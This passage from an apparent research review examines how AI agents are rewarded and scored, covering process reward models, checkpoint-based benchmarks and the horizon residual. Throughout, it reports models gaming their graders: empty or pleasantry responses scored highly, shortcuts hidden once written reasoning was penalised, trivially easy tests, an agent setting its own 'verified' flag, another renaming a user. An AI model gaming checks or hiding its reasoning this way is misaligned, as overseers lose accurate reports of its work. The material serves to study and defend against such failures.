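2. Use this function to fill in the step rewards for the other half.
3. Give the completed records to any learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function misjudges the average total reward of any policy by at most a constant times

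H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here N is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover the policy. If runs become twice as long, keeping the same bound takes 2³ = 8 times as many of them. The number of runs needed grows as a power of the horizon H rather than exponentially, so outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H.

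The result depends on C, which is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular action in a particular state and how often the recorded policy did. If an action in a given state appears in half of the new policy's runs but only 5% of the recorded ones, C is at least 10. If it never appears in the recorded runs, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. In the simpler version of the result, the data must also cover every policy the learner might end up with, because the fitted rewards are fixed before learning starts.

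The theorem requires coverage only of single actions, which can be much easier to get than coverage of whole runs. Suppose the recorded policy pressed one of two buttons at random for 20 steps, and the state is the step number. A policy that always presses the left button has a ratio of 2 at every step, but its complete run is 2²⁰ (about a million) times rarer in the data than under the policy itself.

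For language models, this advantage largely disappears. The usual analysis treats all the text so far as the state, so the last state and action identify the entire run, and the two ratios become equal. The theorem still holds, but the amount of data required can be impractically large. Step rewards don't remove the problem, because the standard guarantees for learning from them also depend on C.

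### Making step rewards from outcomes

Jia and colleagues also examined a popular way of producing step rewards without human labels. A reference policy tries to finish the task many times from each point, and the score is based on the share of attempts that succeed. The trainer can reward each action with its Q-value, which is the chance of success after taking it, or with its advantage, which is how much the action changed that chance. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any reference policy works as a step reward, while Q-values can lead the learner to a worse policy.

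For example, suppose an agent must choose between two three-step routes. The left route succeeds 90% of the time whatever the agent does. The right route always succeeds if the agent makes the correct last move, but the reference policy makes that move only 30% of the time. The reference policy picks each route half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 0.6.

| Route | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
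|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Right, with the correct last move | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.6 | −0.3 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.4 |

Adding up Q-values counts the same prospect of success three times, so the agent prefers a route that looks promising at every step to one that succeeds. When advantages are added up instead, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with the potential-based bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell. Advantages are in effect the outcome reward plus such a bonus, with the reference policy's chance of success as the potential.

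### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, the recorded total is the sum of the true step rewards, so both kinds of data describe the same objective. In practice, people often want step labels because they contain information that the outcome doesn't. If a final-answer check supplies the totals, the sound and flawed solutions to the fraction problem both get 1. Traces A and C of the refund agent also get equal totals from a check of the final records, and adding more runs to the data doesn't change that.

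The theorem also bounds only an average over a policy's runs, whereas an auditor wants to know which step went wrong in a particular run. It is therefore a good argument against buying step labels just to make training more efficient, but not against having someone examine the steps.

### When the score becomes the target

Training a model on a reward model's scores is a harder test of the reward model than using it to choose among finished solutions. Those solutions were not written to score well, whereas training shifts the model towards whatever does, including anything the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

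Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on the labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, then used it to train several Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up the rewards from that step onwards. Under this rule, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, one model's average score on five maths tests had dropped to around 30, below the 39.5 it scored before training.

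They found three kinds of gaming:

- **Thinking without solving.** General remarks about the problem scored higher than attempts at the solution, which contained mistakes. Summing the scores widened the gap, and the model learned to produce only the remarks.
- **A single step.** One way of calculating the average for comparison penalised responses with more steps. The model responded by writing everything as one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of grading step by step.
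- **No steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right and can't tell that no solution will follow, so it gave these responses high scores.

Their main remedy is to value each step by the lowest score among that step and all later ones, and to give no credit to steps after the lowest-scoring one. This prevented the first kind of gaming, and a different average prevented the second. The third kind returned in every experiment that relied on step scores alone, in one case after 270 updates.

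Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average on the five tests, 53.3, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for answer checks alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, on which the combined method scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. The three methods' averages on the other four tests differ by only about a point, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the combination is stable than that it is more accurate.

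Checking answers didn't always prevent training from collapsing either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed within five updates, around update 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and the step scorer's training data contained no such repetition. Withholding the reward from responses that a repetition detector caught barely helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

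### Testing the graders themselves

Tiwari and colleagues ran progressively harder tests on two sizes of the Skywork model and one Qwen model, starting with edits to solutions. Rewording a solution without changing its meaning moved the score by less than 0.1 in the great majority of cases, as it should. But inserting a false assumption lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen model. Removing the question lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07, although judging a solution seems to require knowing the problem.

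Next, they searched for short strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, adding 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell.

Qwen's resistance did not carry over to training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult maths contest, using only a reward model's scores. With Qwen's scores, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so under the minimum rule there is no weak step to lower the score. The rule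 prevents a model from raising a bad solution's score by adding good steps, but it doesn't penalise a model for leaving out the solution.

With the smaller Skywork model's scores, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. These responses were elaborate and wrong. To find out how much of the gain was style, the researchers reworded the responses to a new set of problems and scored them again:

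| Responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest can't have been much of an improvement in solving problems, because accuracy was close to zero.

The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so AIME may have been too hard for it to earn reward by solving the problems correctly. A more capable model could have found correct solutions before it found the tricks. That would help explain why Cheng and colleagues got useful gains from step scores for a while. Their training still went wrong eventually, so a stronger model and easier problems probably delay the failure rather than prevent it.

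An agent can't use empty pleasantries to earn rewards that are computed from the environment's state, as in BEACON. Writing a pleasantry doesn't add a refund to a payments database, for example.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Grading that text can make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

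A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% fall was in the frequency of words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

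Anyone who judged this run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer, when they were probably becoming more common. Google cites the run as a reason it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Likewise, a developer who wants auditors to learn from the explanations in an agent's trace shouldn't train the agent to make them look good. An auditor can still grade the steps after training, as long as the developer doesn't use the grades for further training.

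### Training on approval

Even when each step is scored accurately, an agent can spread misconduct over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. In one experiment, a language model was rewarded first for writing tests for a programming problem and then for writing code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code would pass. Measured reward went up, but the code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

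The model had a reason to write easy tests because ordinary training gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Each action is trained only on

r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must form this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

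Suppose a refund agent can either ask a customer for identification, which gets an approval score of 1 from the overseer, or write the "verified" flag itself, which gets 0. A completed refund earns the agent a reward of 5. Asking for identification leads to a completed refund only 60% of the time, while writing the flag always does.

| First action | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
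|---|---|---|
| Ask for identification | 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 | 1 |
| Write the flag | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours writing the flag, even though the overseer scored both actions sensibly, while MONA favours asking. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when a MONA agent chooses an action, its training gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards. In the programming experiment, MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training but produced much better code. The researchers report similar results for a model that reviews loan applications and can hide an applicant's nationality in coded notes, and for a simulated agent in a grid, where it can block the camera recording its score.

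The drawback is that the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would have discouraged it. For this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

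MONA also depends entirely on the overseer's judgement of single actions. If a model earns full marks for "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", it does so in one step, so MONA would leave that incentive in place. MONA would also leave the incentive to write the flag in trace D if the designer added an immediate reward for passing the "verified" checkpoint. The agent would earn that reward as soon as it wrote the flag, and only strong enough disapproval from the overseer could outweigh it.

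## Scoring long tasks by checkpoints

After a run, the verifier has a list of checkpoints that the agent passed or missed. People comparing agents usually want a single number, so benchmark designers must decide whether order matters, how much a forbidden event lowers the score, and how much credit an unfinished task deserves. Their decisions differ so much that the same run can score 0.9 under one rule and 0 under another.

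### How ToolSandbox matches a run to its milestones

ToolSandbox has one of the more elaborate scoring methods. Its text-message task has four milestones: the assistant must turn on the cellular service (1), search the contacts before or after that (2), call the send tool (3) and leave the right message in the database (4). In the example that Lu and colleagues give, the assistant tries to send the message too early and then recovers:

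| Step | What happens | Milestone it can count towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant searches the contacts | 2 |
| 2 | It calls the send tool, which fails because the service is off | None |
| 3 | It turns the service on | 1 |
| 4 | It calls the send tool again | 3 |
| 5 | The message appears in the database | 4 |

The scorer calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of step and milestone. It then looks for the assignment of milestones to steps that has the highest average similarity and respects the order graph. The call at step 2 matches milestone 3, but milestone 1 must come first, so using that call would mean assigning milestone 1 to step 1, when the service was still off. The best assignment uses the second call, and the failed call doesn't lower the score. Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately, by counting turns.

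How the scorer measures similarity depends on the kind of data. The cellular setting and the message's phone number must match exactly. For the message text, the scorer uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the expected text is "Dinner is at eight" and the assistant sends "Dinner at eight", the three shared words make up all of the sent text and three quarters of the expected text. The score is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.857.

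The scorer combines the scores for the phone number and the text by taking their geometric mean, √(1 × 0.857) = 0.926. If the other three milestones score 1, the run scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.926) / 4 = 0.98. If the number is wrong, the geometric mean is 0 however good the text is, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.43 with this text.

A milestone can also refer to an earlier one. For example, a check can test whether a database stayed unchanged between two milestones, or whether the assistant used the output of a tool call from one milestone at a later one. A shop could use the second kind of check to confirm that a refund uses the customer ID returned by the identity lookup.

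### Forbidden events

ToolSandbox applies its forbidden events, or minefields, after it has scored the milestones:

score = milestone score × (1 if the run has no similarity to any forbidden event, otherwise 0).

Any similarity above zero to a forbidden event, or minefield, reduces the whole score to 0, so the designer has to define each minefield with checks that return exactly 0 for harmless actions. Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields in tasks that the assistant can't complete. In one, the assistant needs the current time, but the tool that supplies it is missing. GPT-4 made up a timestamp and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, so it scored 0.

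An agent can avoid forbidden events by doing nothing. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 76.8 out of 100 on these impossible tasks in the 2024 tests, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. On tasks that needed several tool calls, Mistral scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1. Mistral often made no tool call when one was needed, and Lu and colleagues describe its high score on the impossible tasks as a side effect of this.

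Writing these checks takes a lot of work. One expert wrote the 1,032 scenarios with their milestones and minefields, a second tried to complete the tasks by hand, and then several models attempted them in at least four rounds of tests. To save effort, the expert built complicated scenarios from simple ones and reused milestones when only the wording of the request changed. Lu and colleagues still say the method is hard to scale. Generated milestone graphs such as DynSTEER's are meant to solve this problem.

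### One run, four scores

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, simulate a small software company and give agents 175 office tasks in it. Each checkpoint is worth a number of points, and the score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Half of the credit therefore depends on finishing.

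The table compares this formula with three other rules for a task with ten equal checkpoints, assuming each checkpoint is either fully passed or fully missed.

| Run | Plain fraction | TheAgentCompany | ToolSandbox | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passed, no forbidden event | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten passed, one forbidden event | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine passed, no forbidden event | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
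| Nine passed, one forbidden event | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule gives full marks to a run that passes every checkpoint but also commits a forbidden event, even though the rule looks the strictest. Only ToolSandbox's rule penalizes the forbidden event. It gives the run a zero, but an agent that did nothing would also score zero, so an auditor should see the milestone score and the forbidden events separately as well as the product.

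The plain fraction also gives every missed checkpoint the same weight. A refund agent that passes three of its four checkpoints scores 0.75 whether it forgot to notify the customer, paid someone it had not verified, or announced a refund it never made. Giving verification more weight would lower the score for paying an unverified person, but the agent could still make up for skipping verification by passing other checkpoints.

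Averaging over many tasks also hides how many of them an agent finished. Under TheAgentCompany's formula, an agent that does 90% of every task but finishes none averages 0.45. An agent that finishes 45% of the tasks and achieves nothing on the rest gets the same average, though most employers would find it much more useful.

The best agent that Xu, Song and colleagues tested, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% under the formula. We can calculate from these figures that it earned an average of 48.3% of the points (2 × 39.3 − 30.3).

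### Checkpoints that are parts of the final state

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, bank records and a previous report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average. The benchmark checks only the final state against these checkpoints, in no fixed order, so that agents can take different valid routes.

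These checkpoints are parts of a single final-state check, the kind that accepts trace C even though the agent pays before verifying. A final-state check can detect the wrong order only if the environment has recorded it, for example by storing the time of each verification and refund. Even then, the check is unreliable if the agent can edit those times.

Final-state checkpoints also remove credit for a condition that held and later lapsed, whereas the definition based on first times keeps it. Removing credit is usually right for a document that the agent completed and then overwrote, but wrong for a temporary condition such as an open customer session.

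Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use the same approach for 46 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, such as repairing a climate-data program. A program inspects the files and test results at the end of the run, gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and calculates the weighted average

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).

The weights are equal by default. A subtask can earn partial credit, for instance when a reproduced measurement is close to the published one.

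*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to 77 tasks and uses "checkpoint" in yet another sense, to mean a reading of the score every 30 minutes during a three-hour run. These readings show when a run lost progress. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the reading at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of them were in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin an earlier position.

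Most of TheAgentCompany's checks examine the environment, but some examine the agent's browsing history or sequence of actions, which lets them detect things that don't show up in the final state.

### How far partial and full scores diverge

If an agent's average partial score is p and it fully completes a share f of the tasks, its average score on the unfinished tasks is (p − f) / (1 − f). The table shows this score for several leading results. The cyber range figures cover ten attempts at one 32-step task, a simulated attack on a company's network.

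| Test and system | Average partial score | Fully completed | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 21% | 43% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (modified), Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 42% | 62% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 | 51% | 20% | 39% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 43% | 46% |
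| Cyber range, Claude Mythos Preview | 69% | 30% | 55% |

These systems typically get between a quarter and three fifths of the way through the tasks they don't finish. Comparing rows is risky because each benchmark divides its tasks differently, and a designer can raise the partial scores just by adding easy checkpoints.

**OSWorld 2.0.** In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Part of the gap arises because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. If a task has 27 independent checkpoints, an agent needs a 97.5% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing them all. With a 54.8% chance at each, it would pass all 27 about once in ten million attempts. Opus does far better because it gets nearly everything right on some tasks and much less on others.

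Partial scores and completion rates can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). The two measures also diverge as tasks get longer. Both agents completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none of those that take over 163 minutes, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks.

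Scores rose quickly later in 2026. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7%. That run used modified tasks and grading, so it isn't directly comparable with the original results. Simular Sai, an agent from Simular AI, has a partial score of 73.0% and a completion rate of 28.25%. Its partial score is only about five points below Fable's, but its completion rate is more than 13 points lower.

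OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev lists the 72.6% as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. The research group Epoch AI charts the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passed, so comparing OpenAI's figure with that chart would make Astra look far ahead of agents that may be close to it.

On the original 46 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.51. It fully completed nine tasks (19.6%) and scored at least 0.95 on 13 (28.3%). Of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 reached 0.95 and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress that pass-or-fail scoring would not have shown. For example, Kimi K2.6 reached 0.95 on no task but scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five.

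In version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.69, fully completed 42.9% of the tasks and scored at least 0.95 on 48.1%. The gap between partial-credit and pass-or-fail scores is largest on the new tasks that ask the agent to rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of its behaviour. Across 15 models, the average on these tasks was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring.

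**The cyber range.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the range, estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI found that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best run at any budget completed 22 steps.

Two months later, in April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions in ten attempts by a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten by GPT-5.5. The range has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting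 off alarms, so these scores don't measure how the attack would go against a well-defended network.

### Which question each score answers

The completion rate measures how often someone could hand over a task and use the result. It is the better guide for a company that wants finished expense claims, because a claim with one wrong amount may be useless. Unfinished work is also expensive. In the second set of terminal tests, Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task.

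A partial score measures how much of the specified result exists when the agent stops. Researchers need it to compare agents that complete few or no tasks. In the original terminal benchmark, for example, ten of the 17 models fully completed none. Partial scores may also give early warning of progress, because a model that often comes close to completing tasks may soon complete them. But partial scores and completion rates can rank models differently. In that benchmark, the rank correlation between the models' average scores and how often they scored at least 0.95 was 0.74.

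The number of steps an attacker completes matters even if the attack fails, because an intruder who gets halfway through a network can already do damage. A half-finished repair, by contrast, may be worthless.

A partial score can also help locate a failure. In one ToolSandbox run, GPT-4o ran out of turns before completing the task, but the milestones it had reached showed that it had fixed the phone's settings and obtained its location. Lu and colleagues concluded that it needed to deal with the settings in fewer turns.

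None of these scores covers behavior that the designer left out of the specification. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore reports harmful side effects separately from its scores for some tasks.

### Predicting the whole task from its stages

Testing each stage of a task separately might give an agent's chance of finishing, which a partial score doesn't directly give. Peng and colleagues propose testing the same agent on each stage from a prepared starting point and then combining the results.

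Let qᵢ be the probability that the agent passes stage i when all the earlier stages are correctly in place. The chance of passing two stages is the chance of passing the first, multiplied by the chance of passing the second given that the first succeeded. If we repeat this for every stage, we get the product baseline:

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

With four stages at 0.8 each, the baseline is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. An agent that completes 41% of such tasks is doing as well as its stage scores predict. The 20% chance of failing at each stage is enough to explain its failures, without supposing that it forgets the goal or becomes confused by a long history.

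Suppose instead that the agent completes only 10% of the full tasks. Peng and colleagues measure the difference with the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of expected success divided by observed success:

ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41.

The residual is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A residual of 1.41 nats means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it went back and repaired an earlier mistake.

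The logarithm lets us divide the difference among the stages. If rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i in a full run after passing all the earlier ones, the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ / rᵢ). Peng and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four stages. These correspond to the following success rates:

| Stage | From a prepared start | In the full run | Contribution in nats |
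|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| **Whole task** | **0.41** | **0.10** | **1.4** |

The largest drop is at stage 3, so it makes sense to investigate that stage first. The cause may be earlier, though, since an agent could make a bad change at stage 1 that has no visible effect until stage 3.

Averages can distort the prediction when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes every stage of half the tasks, but has only a 0.6 chance at each stage of the other half. Its average stage score is 0.8, and multiplying that across the four stages gives 0.41 again. The correct prediction is the average of 1⁴ and 0.6⁴, or 0.56. If the agent completed 41% of the full tasks, multiplying the averages would hide its shortfall from 0.56. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying within each task before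 averaging.

The residual also needs a lot of data. Their approximate formula for its variance is

Σ (1 − qᵢ) / (mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P) / (m₀P),

where mᵢ is the number of trials of stage i, m₀ is the number of full runs and P is the observed rate of success. With 50 trials of each of the four stages and 50 full runs, the variance is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. A 95% interval for the residual then runs from about 0.5 to 2.3 nats, so the agent could be falling short of the prediction by a factor of anything from 1.7 to 10. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, which are also the most expensive to repeat.

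### Clean starts and inherited work

Two software benchmarks have compared agents that start each stage from a correct state with agents that build on their own earlier work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development with its own tests. In the independent setting, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous setting, it keeps working on its own version of the code, and new milestones become available as it completes the ones they depend on.

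Scores were above 80% in the independent setting. In the continuous setting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.03%, and no agent fully resolved more than 13.37% of the milestones. The gap was widest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the independent setting and 21.1% in the continuous one.

The score is the harmonic mean of two measures. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

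precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 to keep working. Suppose an agent fixes all 17 but breaks 100 (1.6%) of the working tests. Its recall is 1, its precision is 18/118 = 0.15, and its score is 0.26. Breaking a small share of the working tests can therefore lower the score sharply.

This matches the experimental results. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate as the projects went on, while their cumulative precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's errors and found that failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems in later ones.

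We can't calculate a horizon residual from the 80% and 38% because they are average partial scores, not probabilities of success. Peng and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet combined the independent results along the dependency graph.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It contains 100 chains of related bugs, most of them three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. In one setting, the agent starts each bug with all the earlier ones correctly fixed. In the other, it builds on its own earlier fixes and continues even after a failure. Across seven models and three ways of managing their context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first setting and 36.5% in the second.

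The later bugs were not harder in themselves. These are the figures for GPT-5.5 on the chains of three:

| Starting state | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bugs correctly fixed | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own earlier work | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

Success on whole chains fell less than success on individual bugs, which dropped by more than a third. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from a correct state, and in 17.0% when they continued from their own work. The 20.0% is effectively a product baseline calculated within each chain, because the agent attempted each bug separately. The residual is therefore only ln(20.0 / 17.0) = 0.16 nats.

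These results are compatible because the residual depends only on whether the agent gets through every stage. Once the agent fails one stage, the whole chain counts as a failure, so later failures don't change the residual. The score for individual bugs includes the attempts made after that first failure.

GPT-5.5's results show how much an early failure matters. When building on its own work, it fixed all the bugs in about 22.7% of chains. Together with the table, this implies that it fixed the third bug in at least 56% of the chains where it had fixed the first two, and in at most about 9% of the others. From a correct start, it would have fixed the third bug in at least 59% of those other chains, so the earlier failures, rather than harder bugs, must account for most of the difference.

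ChainSWE therefore suggests that the product baseline is a reasonable guide for an agent that must complete a short chain perfectly. Scores from clean starts are far too optimistic for an agent that maintains the same code for months and will sometimes fail. The evidence on whole chains is limited, because the difference of three percentage points comes from only 100 chains, three of which had more than three bugs.

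### Why success from a reset doesn't carry over

A reset gives the agent earlier work that is known to be correct. In a continuous run, the agent continues from whatever it produced itself, and even work that passes its own tests may not suit the next stage. The same handover problem arises when training an agent on one checkpoint at a time.

Jin and colleagues give an example of an agent that did too little. The original developers had changed five files to fix a bug in MONAI, a medical-imaging library, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A test for a later bug failed because the other changes were missing. In another project, the agent did too much, rewriting three files that the developers had left alone. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. Where the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, doing too little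 was about nine times as common as doing too much.

In the tests that kept the agent's full history of each attempt, agents building on their own work failed on 663 second and third bugs. They had fixed 318 of these (48%) when starting from a correct state. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to accumulated errors. That is probably too many, because agents' results vary from run to run, and they would have failed on some of these bugs in a second attempt from a correct state. Some of the later tests also depend on details that the earlier bug reports never mentioned, so no agent could have prepared for them.

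Letting the agent remember its work on earlier bugs made little difference. Success on individual bugs was 36.9% with the earlier conversation and 36.5% without it, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. This suggests that the main problem is faults in the code, which remain even when the agent remembers how they came about.

### What the residual cannot show

A residual measures a gap between the results of two test procedures, and several differences between the procedures could produce it. Starting an agent at stage 3 may reveal how to divide up the task, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. Separate stages may also allow more total time or more retries than one long run. And if the agent solves stage 2 in an unusual but valid way, the prepared start for stage 3 may not resemble any state it would have reached by itself.

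Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable ways of preparing the stages could give residuals with opposite signs. They recommend fixing the stages and starting points before the full runs, repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices, and calling a result robust only if the sign stays the same.

Researchers have to change one thing at a time to find the cause. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the length and format of a model's history fixed and varied only the number of errors in it. More errors made the model less accurate at the same point in the task, which shows that the content of the history matters as well as its length. They contrast this with a benchmark of very long software tasks, where none of the 71 runs that compressed the agent's history succeeded, while 8.9% of the other runs did. Compression may have caused the failures, or the agents may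 have needed it mostly in runs that were already going badly.

Faulty verifiers can also create a residual. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with hand-written verifiers in 1.4% of cases and with tests taken from existing software projects in 32.4%. At the higher rate, test errors alone could have a larger effect than the 0.16-nat residual in ChainSWE.

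## How a checkpoint can be passed without the work

In trace D, the refund agent passes the identity checkpoint by setting the customer's "verified" flag itself. The software worked as designed. The shop wanted an identity check, but the checkpoint it wrote tested only the flag, which the agent was allowed to edit.

A check on the environment's state is harder to fool than a model that grades steps, but it can still fail in three ways. The written condition may not match the intended state, the verifier may not read what the condition describes, or the evidence it reads may not reflect the truth.

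### From the intended state to the evidence

A written condition often leaves out part of what its author meant. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They also trained the grasp separately, rewarding the arm when the brick was above the table. That condition doesn't specify which part of the brick to measure. If a program measured the height of the face that starts at the bottom, the arm could pass by flipping the brick over without gripping it.

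Even if the condition is right, the verifier may check the wrong evidence. In TheAgentCompany's simulated office, some tasks require the agent to contact a particular colleague. Xu, Song and colleagues describe a run in which the agent couldn't find the right person in the company's chat program, so it renamed another user to match. If the condition were "the agent asked the right person", a verifier that looked for the person's display name would pass this run, while one that looked for a permanent account number would not.

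Third, the agent may have written the evidence itself. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference list, requiring an exact match for details such as account numbers and using a language model to judge free text such as messages. When the researchers used this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. This happened on search tasks, where the agent's answer is the only action to check, so the verdict depended almost entirely on text the agent had written. The researchers stopped this behavior by adding a check on the style of the text.

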